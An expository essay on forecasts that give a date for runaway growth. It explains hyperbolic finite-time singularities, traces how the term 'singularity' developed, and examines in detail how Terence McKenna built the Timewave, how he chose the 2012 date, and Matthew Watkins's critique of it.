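# Dated Endpoints of Technological Acceleration: The Timewave, Hyperbolic Fits and Singularity Forecasts

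## How a growth curve can yield a date

Some forecasts of accelerating change include a date. The American writer Terence McKenna held that novelty, his word for the growth of complexity and connection in the universe, would peak in 2012. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published an equation in which world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and puts the Singularity, a period when technology changes human life faster than people can follow, at 2045. Each date is an endpoint, when the process being forecast ends, becomes infinite or changes in kind.

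Most such forecasters choose a quantity with a long record, such as the number of people alive, the world's economic output or the speed of computers. They fit a curve to the record, extend it beyond the last measurement and read off the date at which it reaches infinity or crosses some important level. McKenna is a partial exception, since he derived his curve from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and then had to decide how to align it with the calendar.

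How firmly a date follows from a curve depends a good deal on the curve's family. Some curves have a built-in endpoint, but for those that don't, the forecaster has to supply one from outside the curve.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Take a quantity that stands at 10 in year 0 and at 20 in year 10. If it grows exponentially, it gains the same percentage every year and its doubling time never changes, so it stands at 40 in year 20, at 80 in year 30 and at 10,240 in year 100. Write N for the quantity, t for time and dN/dt for the speed at which N grows. Exponential growth then obeys

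dN/dt = rN,

where r is a fixed rate, about 7 percent a year in this example. The solution is N = N₀eʳᵗ, with N₀ the starting value and e roughly 2.718. Whatever date one puts in for t, the answer is a finite number. The curve rises without limit but, as the physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, it has no singularity at any finite time.

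An exponential curve therefore yields a date only when the forecaster adds a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculates when the curve will cross it. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, took processor performance as a rough measure of machine intelligence and assumed that it doubles every 18 months. At that pace, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by only about five years. But the estimates of the brain's computing power that Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a range that shifts the date by about 57 years.

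Hyperbolic growth needs no threshold. Here the percentage rate of growth itself rises in proportion to the size of the quantity:

dN/dt = N²/C,

where C is a constant. With C = 200, the quantity grows at 5 percent a year when it stands at 10, at 10 percent when it stands at 20 and at 20 percent when it stands at 40. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half. Each doubling uses up half of the time that was left, and since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … comes to 20, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20.

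The formula for the curve comes most easily from the reciprocal, 1/N. By the chain rule of calculus,

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −1/C.

The right-hand side is constant, so 1/N falls along a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date t*. Then 1/N = (t* − t)/C, and turning both sides upside down gives

N = C/(t* − t).

In the example, 1/N starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.005 a year, so it reaches zero in year 20. As 1/N goes to zero, N goes to infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and t* is the blow-up date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) repeats the economist Robert Solow's quip about it, that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually pass any bound and quite another to say that it will do so "before Christmas".

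A blow-up does not require the square in N². Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that one follows whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power of the quantity. The date, however, depends on the power. Suppose that dN/dt is proportional to Nⁿ and that growth starts at 5 percent a year. The blow-up comes after 20 years with n = 2, after 40 with n = 1.5, and after 200 with n = 1.1. With n = 1, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite in finite time.

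Not every accelerating curve reaches infinity on a finite date, either. In Kendiukhov's example, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity. This produces a double exponential, a curve that might run 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 at equal intervals. It soon exceeds any ordinary exponential but remains finite on every date.

Logistic growth begins like exponential growth and then runs into a ceiling, K:

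dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and barely affects growth. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. With a ceiling of 100, a quantity that goes from 10 to 20 in ten years reaches 36 in year 20 and its midpoint of 50 in year 27, when it is growing fastest, and then slows as it approaches 100. A logistic curve can also supply a date, that of its midpoint. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a version in which the quantity is knowledge and the ceiling is everything that can be known. The "singularity" is then the historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one.

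### Telling the curves apart

All three examples pass through the same two points, 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (t* = 20) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 28.3 | 40 | 27.3 |
| 19 | 37.3 | 200 | 34.2 |
| 20 | 40 | infinite | 36 |
| 40 | 160 | −10 | 74 |

An observer in year 10 whose measurements are accurate to within 10 percent cannot tell which of the three curves growth is following, even though one reaches infinity in year 20 and another never exceeds 100.

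On ordinary graph paper, exponential and hyperbolic curves look much alike, since both stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Analysts therefore use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. With a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off. A hyperbola climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at t*. When Roodman plotted estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE in this way, the best straight line fitted them poorly.

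An upward bend on such a plot is evidence against a constant growth rate. Kendiukhov treats it as a possible sign of an approaching finite-time singularity, but the evidence for that is weak because a double exponential also bends upwards and has no blow-up date.

The second kind of plot makes both axes logarithmic, and its horizontal axis shows the time remaining before t* instead of the calendar year. The hyperbola is now the straight line, since log N = log C − log(t* − t). Exponential and logistic curves flatten out as t* approaches, because the axis stretches the last years without limit. Roodman's series lies remarkably close to a straight line on these axes. Equal steps along the horizontal axis go from ten years before t* to one year, then to a tenth of a year, and never reach t*. A straight line that continues past the edge of the page therefore represents unlimited growth within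 the final months before t*.

The method is also circular in that one must choose t* before drawing the horizontal axis. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the date along with the other parameters for world population, many different solutions did almost equally well, with typical errors differing by a few percent at most. They then fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and found that all three plots captured the acceleration, with fits of varying quality. Old data help little in choosing between such dates, so nearly all the information about the date comes from the most recent measurements. The year 1000, for example, is 1,030 years before 2030 and 1,050 years before 2050, a difference of 2 percent, which hardly moves a point on a logarithmic axis.

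Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/N against ordinary calendar time, a method physicists use for quantities that diverge. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, and the blow-up date is where the line meets the time axis. This avoids the circularity of guessing the date beforehand, but finding it still requires extending the line beyond the data. In the example above, the observer in year 10 sees a line that has fallen only halfway to zero.

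The ceiling of a logistic curve is just as hard to estimate from early data. Raising the ceiling in the table from 100 to 1,000, while keeping the values for years 0 and 10, changes the value in year 5 only from 14.3 to 14.2. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar test, in which estimates of the ceiling from early and middle data alone were extremely uncertain. Better measurements would help if the process were known to be logistic, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on S-shaped curves in general, notes that a real process need not slow down in the way the logistic equation prescribes. One of its examples is a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide until the lowest begins to slow, so even perfect data from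 before that point cannot show which ceiling a process will approach.

### Meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity or otherwise stops behaving regularly. The hyperbola has one at t*, where the formula divides by zero. Beyond t* it gives negative values, such as the −10 in the table, which are meaningless for a population or an economy. A model usually stops applying where it goes to infinity. Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in physics.

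The word "singularity" entered discussions of the future through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman machines.

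The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument rests on this feedback loop and involves no fitted curve. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century.

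Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used "singularity" for such an event in 1983 and made the term widely known ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This singularity is a limit on prediction, because people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Vinge expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023, and wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

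Vinge based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so his is a threshold date rather than a blow-up date. He acknowledged that the threshold was uncertain, reporting that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than is generally believed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, the Singularity might never come, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

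Writers often conflate these meanings. Sandberg lists nine senses of "technological singularity" and says that few if any people find the literal one, infinite progress in finite time, plausible. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Walsh adds that whether growth is exponential depends on the measure, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a true hyperbola, however, still goes to infinity at t*.

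The meanings can also conflict. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge and Good. In Vinge's view, nobody can predict anything that far beyond the event, and in Good's view, progress after it should be much faster than the old trend.

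In one scenario, an intelligence explosion would also be a mathematical singularity. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes it from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, because the designers now work twice as fast, and the next takes six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity, though perhaps far above human ability. Walsh applies the same arithmetic to the size of the improvements. If each generation of machines gains only half as much intelligence as the one before, a system can go on improving itself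 forever and never become more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

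## How Terence McKenna built the Timewave and dated its end to 2012

The Timewave, Terence McKenna's graph of novelty through history, also fits infinitely many stages into a finite time. Each cycle is 64 times shorter than the one before, and on the last day the cycles shrink to hours, minutes and seconds. McKenna derived the graph's shape from the I Ching and set its end date using his own judgement of which events had mattered most.

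### McKenna and La Chorrera

McKenna (1946–2000) grew up in a small town in western Colorado and went to Berkeley in 1965, where he studied ecology and shamanism. He later became one of the best-known American speakers on psychedelic drugs. The journalist John Horgan described a 1999 meeting with him in *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (Scientific American, 2012). Horgan considered him more "a performance artist or jester" than a scientist or philosopher, and meant it as a compliment.

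In 1971 McKenna, his brother Dennis and three friends travelled to La Chorrera, a settlement in the Colombian Amazon. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *True Hallucinations*, McKenna's memoir of the journey, they were looking for a plant the Witoto people use to talk to elf-like "little men". They also took large amounts of psilocybin mushrooms. The brothers then tried an experiment that, as McKenna explains in *The Archaic Revival* (1991), was meant to give them a continuous readout from a higher mind he called the Overmind. He claimed only that his theory of what followed was better than any his critics had proposed, not that the experiment had worked.

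Afterwards, McKenna heard a voice in his head and began a long preoccupation with time. *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities* (Whitesides and Hoopes, 2012), a history of beliefs about 2012, quotes a 1985 recording in which he says the voice told him he was looking at "the fractal map of all of space and time". A fractal is a shape that looks much the same at every magnification, as a coastline does. The brothers set out the theory in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975), and McKenna kept revising it and explaining it in talks for the rest of his life.

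### Novelty and habit

McKenna thought novelty had been growing since the birth of the universe. At first there was only hot plasma, too energetic for atoms to form. As it cooled, atoms appeared, then stars, which made the heavier elements. Carbon chemistry, life, animals, culture, language and writing followed in turn. Each stage took less time than the one before. McKenna placed the briefest and strangest epochs at the end of time, whereas physicists place them just after the Big Bang.

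The opposite of novelty is habit, which is repetitive and conservative. *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism* (St John, 2023), an excerpt from a biography, reports that the biologist Rupert Sheldrake suggested the word "habit" to McKenna. McKenna thought that novelty and habit contend in every process, with novelty gaining over the long run but often losing ground for a while. These reversals set his theory apart from smooth growth curves and led him to liken novelty to the Tao, the force in Chinese thought that builds things up and tears them down.

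Novelty in this sense need not be good. When Horgan asked about Nazi Germany, the hydrogen bomb and AIDS, McKenna granted that novelty may bring suffering and death, though he believed that progress generally came out of such catastrophes. Novelty also has no unit, so nobody can measure how much there was in 1492 or 1493 and check the graph against an independent record.

### From 64 hexagrams to 384 numbers

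The I Ching contains 64 figures called hexagrams. Each is a stack of six lines that are either solid or broken, which allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Their traditional order, the King Wen sequence, consists of 32 pairs. In most pairs, the second hexagram is the first turned upside down. Eight hexagrams look the same upside down, so the sequence pairs each of them with the hexagram that has its solid and broken lines swapped.

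McKenna wanted to know what governed the order of the pairs, so he counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. In the table, 1 stands for a solid line and 0 for a broken one.

| Hexagram | Lines, from bottom to top | Lines that change on the way to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111111 | 6 |
| 2 | 000000 | 2 |
| 3 | 100010 | 4 |
| 4 | 010001 | 4 |
| 5 | 111010 | 4 |
| 6 | 010111 | 3 |
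| 7 | 010000 | 2 |

There are 64 such numbers, counting the step from the last hexagram back to the first. Watkins's *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?* lists them all. Forty-eight are even and sixteen are odd, a ratio of three to one, and there are no fives.

McKenna took this as a sign of design. He reported a computer search through more than 27,000 random sequences built from pairs in the same way. Only four had the three-to-one ratio, no fives and symmetry between the two ends of the graph. That is about 1 in 6,750, the figure he gives in *The Archaic Revival*. His *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams* gives 1 in 3,770 for the same search, but that figure does not follow from the counts. Even 1 in 6,750 is evidence only that somebody may have arranged the hexagrams deliberately, not that the arrangement is connected with history.

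This symmetry led McKenna to plot the 64 numbers as a jagged line and lay a copy, rotated by 180 degrees, against the original. The two lines meet at four neighbouring points, where the end of the sequence joins its beginning. Hexagrams that lie opposite each other have numbers that add up to 64, such as 1 and 63. He regarded the joined graphs as the whole I Ching running forwards and backwards at once.

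He then treated this double graph as a single line of a hexagram. Since a hexagram has six lines, he laid six copies end to end. A hexagram also consists of two groups of three lines, the trigrams, so over the six copies he laid two more, each three times as large. Because a hexagram is also a single figure, he added one copy six times as large. Each row is 384 steps long (6 × 64, 2 × 192 and 1 × 384), which is also the number of lines in the complete I Ching.

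The last step reduces the three rows to one number for each of the 384 positions. The description in *The Invisible Landscape* does not yield the numbers printed in the book's own appendix, so Watkins, a British mathematician, worked out the procedure from the manual for McKenna's software. At each position, one measures the gap g between the forward and backward graphs and the difference s between their slopes. The small copies have a weight of 1, the middle ones 3 and the large one 6:

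w = |s₁ + 3s₃ + 6s₆| + |g₁ + 3g₃ + 6g₆|.

The upright bars remove any minus sign. At position 4, for instance, the forward graph has just risen from 2 to 4 and the backward graph from 3 to 8, so the gap between them is 4 and their slopes differ by 3. The two larger copies add nothing because they have advanced so little that their graphs still touch. The result is 3 + 4 = 7.

By position 12, the middle copy, which moves at a third of the speed, has reached its own position 4. It contributes three times the earlier gap and slope difference, which gives 12 and 9. The small copy adds a gap of 2 and a slope difference of 3, and the large copy still adds nothing. The total is (9 + 3) + (12 + 2) = 26. The full list begins 0, 0, 0, 2, 7, 4, 3, 2 and never goes above 79. In parts of the list, the procedure also reverses the sign of the slope differences. This unexplained "half twist" became the centre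 of Watkins's objection.

### The fractal sum

McKenna assigned one day to each of the 384 numbers, partly because thirteen lunar months of 29.53 days come to 383.89 days. He inferred that the I Ching had once served as a calendar. To extend the 384-day pattern over all of history, he stretched it by a factor of 64 and by further powers of 64, then added the results.

By 1974, Royce Kelley and Leon Taylor had computed the wave at Berkeley as 64 tables of 384 terms, and a few years later Peter Broadwell wrote the first program to draw it on a home computer. Peter Meyer, a programmer who met McKenna in 1985, gives this account in *History of the Timewave Zero Software* (1999). Meyer found McKenna's explanations "less than clear" and devised a new formula in 1986. The 1975 version had added ever longer copies of the wave reaching into the past, but the wave was not a true fractal until Meyer's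 formula also added ever shorter copies.

Let x be the number of days before the end, and let v(x) be the number at position x in the list. The list starts again after 384 days, and between whole days v follows a straight line from one number to the next. The height of the wave, as Meyer defines it in *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave* (1999), is

y(x) = Σ 64ⁱ × v(x/64ⁱ),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers i, negative as well as positive. Written out, it is

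y(x) = … + 64² v(x/64²) + 64 v(x/64) + v(x) + v(64x)/64 + v(64²x)/64² + …

The sum is infinite in both directions but has a finite value. The list begins with three zeros, so the terms on the left are zero once x/64ⁱ drops below 2. The terms on the right shrink by a factor of 64 each time and together never exceed about 1.25. Four days before the end date, v(x) is 7, every term to its left is zero, and the wave's value is between 7 and 8.3.

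The line falls when novelty increases and rises when habit increases, so low values mean high novelty. At x = 0, every term is zero. Audiences often asked why the wave runs in this direction, and McKenna (1996) gave several answers in *Countdown Into Complexity*. An inverted wave would have peaked at an arbitrary number around 700,000, which he found inelegant. He also compared time to a river running down to the sea, and the zero point to the bottom of a bowl where a marble comes to rest.

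Replacing x by 64x moves every term of the sum one place along and multiplies it by 64, so that

y(64x) = 64 y(x).

The wave is therefore exactly 64 times as high 256 days before the end as it is four days before. Despite its rises and falls, it declines roughly in proportion to the time remaining, much as 1/N does in hyperbolic growth, and in this respect its zero point corresponds to a blow-up date. But the formula only counts days back from the end and does not set the end date, so the same wave could end in 1995 or 3000.

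The sum does not depend on the I Ching either. *The Mathematics of Timewave Zero* (Meyer, 1993) notes that any set of 384 numbers with certain properties will produce a fractal wave of this kind, and Meyer's later software included several such sets. The case for preferring McKenna's wave therefore depends on how he derived his 384 numbers from the hexagrams and on how well the result seems to match history.

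### Cycles and resonances

Multiplying 384 days by 64 gives 24,576 days, or about 67.3 years. Multiplying by 64 again gives 1,572,864 days, or about 4,306 years. Repeatedly dividing 384 days by 64 gives 6 days, then 2 hours and 15 minutes, then about 2 minutes. The cycles are nested and all end at the same zero point. McKenna eventually set it at 6 a.m. in La Chorrera on 21 December 2012, so the cycles begin as follows.

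| Length of cycle | Start of its last run |
|---|---|
| 4,306 years | about 2300 BCE |
| 67 years and 104 days | 8 September 1945 |
| 384 days | 3 December 2011 |
| 6 days | 15 December 2012 |
| 2 hours and 15 minutes | 3:45 a.m. on 21 December 2012 |
| about 2 minutes | just before 5:58 a.m. |

McKenna expected each cycle to contain at least as much change as the much longer one before it. In a 1977 summary that Whitesides and Hoopes quote, the writer Robert Anton Wilson wrote that the final 67 years would have more acceleration than the time between Galileo and Hiroshima, and the final 384 days more transformations than all the earlier cycles. A six-day cycle would come next, and so on, "down to a grand climax".

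McKenna also matched the longer cycles to astronomical ones. He compared 67.3 years with six sunspot cycles of 11.2 years, and 4,306 years with two ages of the zodiac. He multiplied by 6 instead of 64 to match the wobble of the Earth's axis, which takes nearly 26,000 years. Such matches are not hard to find with two multipliers to choose from and some leeway in what counts as a match.

McKenna derived what he called resonance from the rule y(64x) = 64y(x). If one date is 64 times as far from the end as another, the wave has the same shape around both, at different sizes, and he believed that events at the earlier date would return in some altered form at the later one. *The Invisible Landscape* cites a precedent for resonance in Chinese thought. Vice's *a chronology of terence mckenna related books ideas people and other things* repeats a passage the book quotes, in which a mountain collapses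 in the west and a bell rings in response in the east.

In 1987, about 25 years before the end, McKenna wrote that the present was in resonance with late Roman times and the beginning of the Dark Ages. Each year on this scale corresponds to 64 years of earlier history, so 25 years before 2012 corresponds to 1,600 years before it, or the year 412. The period from 1945 to 2012 likewise repeats more than four thousand years of history.

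Any two dates will resonate if one chooses the end to suit them. Suppose that the earlier is d₁, the later d₂ and the zero date z. Then z − d₁ must equal 64(z − d₂), which gives

z = (64d₂ − d₁)/63.

*The Zero Date Reconsidered* (Meyer, 2014) applied the formula to the assassinations of Julius Caesar and John F. Kennedy, two sudden political murders with large consequences. They would be in resonance only if the zero date were 28 September 1995. A likeness between two events can therefore support a zero date only if there is some prior reason to think the events belong together.

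McKenna usually supported the Timewave by matching its large descents to well-known upheavals. In an article quoted on the page for *The Fractal Time Software*, he traced a rise in novelty that peaked around 2700 BCE, when the Egyptians were building pyramids, and a return towards habit that lasted until about 900 BCE. Another of his graphs covered 1425 to 1560, a period that included the invention of printing and the European discovery of the Americas.

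At a workshop in March 1996 he offered a test. He said that the twentieth century had so far had only two periods of comparable novelty: October 1928 to October 1929, which ended with the Wall Street crash, and December 1940 to December 1941, which ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor. He said a third had begun on 25 February 1996 and would last until early June. It might bring a communist return to power in Russia, a Chinese attempt on Taiwan, a cure for AIDS or cold fusion. If everyone agreed by midsummer that it had been "kind of a dud", he would count that as real data. The forecast gave definite dates, but its list of possible events was so varied that its success would depend on what people felt had been novel.

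### How the zero date came to be 21 December 2012

Whitesides and Hoopes report that McKenna first set the wave to end on his 25th birthday, 16 November 1971. The day passed without incident, and he tried other dates, including one connected with Comet Kohoutek in 1973. According to St John, the original wave was built from 64-day periods and began with the death of McKenna's mother, Hazelle. Whitesides and Hoopes also link her death to the wave, but treat its use as a later adjustment. St John reads the whole construction as partly an expression of grief.

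By 1975 McKenna had chosen a public event instead. In Meyer's reconstruction, McKenna assumed that a cycle should start at a time of great novelty. Because change seemed to be accelerating so fast, he thought the end could not be far into the twenty-first century. The last 67-year cycle would then have begun around the middle of the twentieth, and the most novel event he could find there was the atomic bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Adding 24,576 days to that date gives 18 November 2012.

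*The Invisible Landscape* gave only the year. In his July 1983 talk *The Syntax of Psychedelic Time*, McKenna named 12 November 2012 and, later the same evening, 15 November. He said he had slid the wave along the calendar until it looked right for the Athens of Pericles, then checked it against the French Revolution, and had grown more confident as other periods seemed to fit. He did not mention Hiroshima when he explained the choice.

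In the same talk, he said someone had told him that the Maya calendar also predicted the end of the world. He was unsure what this meant and suggested that perhaps one simply had to reset the clock. This calendar, the Long Count, is a running count of days. Thirteen periods of 144,000 days form a large cycle of about 5,125 years. The Maya did not expect the calendar to stop when the cycle ended. Maya Decipherment's *Q & A about 2012* (2009) explains that the end of the cycle marks an anniversary of a mythological event in 3114 BCE. Maya texts also describe events from long before that date.

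Western writers had already linked the end of the Maya cycle to an apocalypse. In 1966 the archaeologist Michael Coe wrote that the cycle would end, and the universe with it, on 24 December 2011, a date based on an error. The date 21 December 2012 first appeared in print in 1983, in a table by the archaeologist Robert Sharer. Whitesides and Hoopes think McKenna probably learned of Sharer's date soon afterwards. At a meeting in Ojai, California, in April 1985, McKenna told the audience that the Maya cycle would end at the winter solstice of 2012, "thirty-four days later than the date that I reached" through the I Ching.

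The thirty-four days fit the Hiroshima calculation if McKenna took the solstice to be on 22 December. Meyer recalls that he usually did, because the solstice often falls on that day, although in 2012 it did not. McKenna adopted 22 December as his zero date, then moved it by one day to 21 December, which the software used as its default from 1990. With this date, the last 67-year cycle begins 33 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the event that had led him to 2012.

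McKenna later told the story differently. In "Temporal Resonance", an essay first published in 1987 and reprinted in *The Archaic Revival*, he writes that he chose 21 December 2012 because it gave the "best fit" with history, and learned only afterwards, to his amazement, that the Maya cycle ended on the same day. He still called it a "huge" coincidence to Horgan in 1999. The talks of 1983 and 1985 contradict this account. The coincidence was that two calculations had given dates about a month apart, and McKenna himself then made the dates match.

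### What McKenna expected to happen

McKenna called the end a "concrescence", the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's word for the growing together of many things into one. At the zero point, he wrote, everything would be connected to everything else, history would stop and the nature of time would change. Humanity would enter "hyperspace", which would look like the end of physical laws and would release the mind into the imagination. He also called this final state the transcendental object at the end of time, and believed that it was drawing history towards itself and that prophets and mystics had caught its reflections.

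The version he gave in 1983 was milder and more technological. He expected people to merge through electronic media into a kind of global self, and suggested that by November 2012 enough of them would have done so to make the change irreversible. He disliked hearing that he had predicted the end of the world. He said the date was only the centre of a "cloud of probability", like the position of a particle in quantum mechanics. He also believed that people had become too powerful to remain on the Earth's surface and would have to move into space.

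By 1999 McKenna had added artificial intelligence to the list, which brought his views close to Ray Kurzweil's. He told a New York audience that machines would soon be smarter than any human. If such a machine lacked the compassion of a bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who helps others towards enlightenment, then "our ass is probably grass". Over lunch the next day, he gave Horgan several other possibilities, including a time machine, an alien spaceship and an asteroid a mile and a half wide. He called the forecast "a prediction of an unpredictable event". Vinge also thought no one could foresee the Singularity, but he had named its cause.

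Horgan asked McKenna whether he really thought the apocalypse would come on 21 December 2012. McKenna hesitated and said no. He said he had made one mathematical model of how novelty rises and falls, and that it was "a weak case, because history is not a mathematically defined entity". He still thought it worth trying to show that history obeys laws, even if his model turned out to be wrong.

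## The objections to the Timewave and what happened in 2012

The mathematician Matthew Watkins began as an admirer of Terence McKenna. He was working on a doctorate and already knew the I Ching when he read about the Timewave in a magazine. He later wrote to McKenna offering help with the mathematics. When he got hold of *The Invisible Landscape*, he found many steps with no stated reason. He was also disappointed to learn that McKenna had chosen the 2012 date instead of calculating it. In early 1996 they spent a week discussing the theory at Palenque, a Maya site in Mexico. According to Watkins, McKenna had admitted by their last conversation that the theory appeared to have "no basis in rational thought". McKenna named the critique the Watkins Objection.

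### The half twist

Watkins condensed the derivation of the 384 numbers into one formula. In simplified notation, the number at position k is

w(k) = |e₁s₁ + 3e₃s₃ + 6e₆s₆| + |g₁ + 3g₃ + 6g₆|,

where g and s are the gaps and slope differences between the forward and backward graphs, taken from the small, middle and large copies, and each e is either +1 or −1.

Watkins objected to the e's, which come from an instruction in the manual for McKenna's software to reverse the sign of half of the 64 slope differences. *The Invisible Landscape* does not mention this step. A footnote in the manual calls it the mysterious "half twist" and says the reason for it "is not well understood at present". Meyer, who wrote the manual, came across the step in 1994 while reconstructing the numbers. In a note he later added to Watkins's article, Meyer recalls that he asked McKenna about it at the time and that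 McKenna had no memory of it.

The reversal covers half of each copy. The copies differ in length, so their signs change at different places, which Watkins listed in a table.

| Copy | Positions with a plus sign | Positions with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small, weight 1 | 1–32, 65–96, 129–160, 193–224, 257–288, 321–352 | 33–64, 97–128, 161–192, 225–256, 289–320, 353–384 |
| Middle, weight 3 | 3–98, 195–290 | 1–2, 99–194, 291–384 |
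| Large, weight 6 | 6–197 | 1–5, 198–384 |

Watkins's own table puts the last change in the middle row at 289, but his formula gives 291.

The absolute value bars in the formula remove any overall minus sign, so the twist matters only where the three signs disagree. In the first 32 positions, the signs agree wherever there is a slope difference to reverse, so the twist changes nothing. At position 36 they disagree. The slope differences there are −4, −3 and 1, which become −4, −9 and 6 after weighting. Without the twist, these add up to −7, which the bars turn into 7, and adding the 21 from the gaps gives 28. The twist changes the −4 to +4, so the sum becomes 1 and the result is 22.

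If the same gaps and slopes occurred between positions 65 and 96, where the signs agree, the formula would give 28. The formula can therefore give different numbers to two places where the graphs look identical, depending only on their positions in the sequence. McKenna had presented the numbers as a measure of the graphs' geometry, but Watkins concluded that they could not measure it.

McKenna offered several defences at Palenque. He first said that he could not remember the details of a decision more than twenty years old. Then he pointed to a pattern in the 64 slope differences, which come in opposite pairs, such as −3 at position 4 and 3 at position 62. Watkins answered that the pattern arises only because the backward graph is the forward graph rotated by 180 degrees, so it gives no reason to reverse anything. Finally, McKenna said that the reduction to 384 numbers would not preserve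 some geometric property without the twist. He could not define the property, and Watkins used the table of signs to argue that the twist itself broke the connection with the geometry.

Leaving out the twist produces a different wave. McKenna looked at it and agreed that it did not follow the course of novelty as the original was supposed to. Watkins acknowledged that another zero date might improve the fit but saw no point in looking for one, because the historical matches had been the main reason to take the original wave seriously.

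Nobody knows who introduced the twist. Watkins (2010) thought McKenna had most likely adjusted the numbers to fit history better, but he had no direct evidence. Meyer told him that one of McKenna's programmers might have been responsible. The 1975 edition of *The Invisible Landscape* contains some of their code, but Meyer describes it as mostly illegible and knows of no other surviving copy.

Explaining the twist would not answer Watkins's broader complaint that McKenna could have turned the hexagrams into a graph in countless ways and gave no good reason for choosing this one. Watkins also questioned the use of one day as the basic unit. The length of the day has changed during the Earth's history, and McKenna applied the wave to the formation of stars billions of years before the Earth existed.

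### The replies

After Palenque, McKenna posted his own account of the objection, which Watkins considered unsatisfactory and perhaps misleading. When Watkins complained, McKenna replaced it with an article by Watkins and introduced it as the "strongest and most interesting critique of the timewave" so far, but he did not give up the theory. In *Watkins Answered*, McKenna took the objection to be that his method failed to preserve the qualities it was meant to measure. He went back to the first graph and sorted its segments into thirteen types of line so that he could give each a number. This addressed what the numbers measure, but Watkins had also asked for the reason behind one particular step, and McKenna had already said that he could not remember the reason.

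In November 1997 McKenna announced a revision of the Timewave, which he called a "bombshell" and named the Sheliak Clarification. John Sheliak, whom Watkins describes as a physicist and Meyer as a mathematician, had expressed the construction in vector algebra and produced a new set of 384 numbers. According to the announcement, the half twist had been an error, and the corrected wave fitted history much better.

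Meyer checked the new numbers and found that they did not match those he obtained by leaving out the twist. In *WEN_GRPH*, a description of the program he used, he infers that Sheliak must also have changed something else, and he doubts that the result corrects the original. Watkins called Sheliak's document "incredibly dense and unnecessarily complicated".

Sheliak accepted the technical point about the twist, but his revision undermines the historical argument for the Timewave. McKenna had spent more than twenty years showing audiences how well the original wave matched the past. If that wave contained an error, its matches were accidental, and McKenna had been unable to tell accidental matches from real ones. The revised wave therefore needed better evidence than his opinion that it fitted history.

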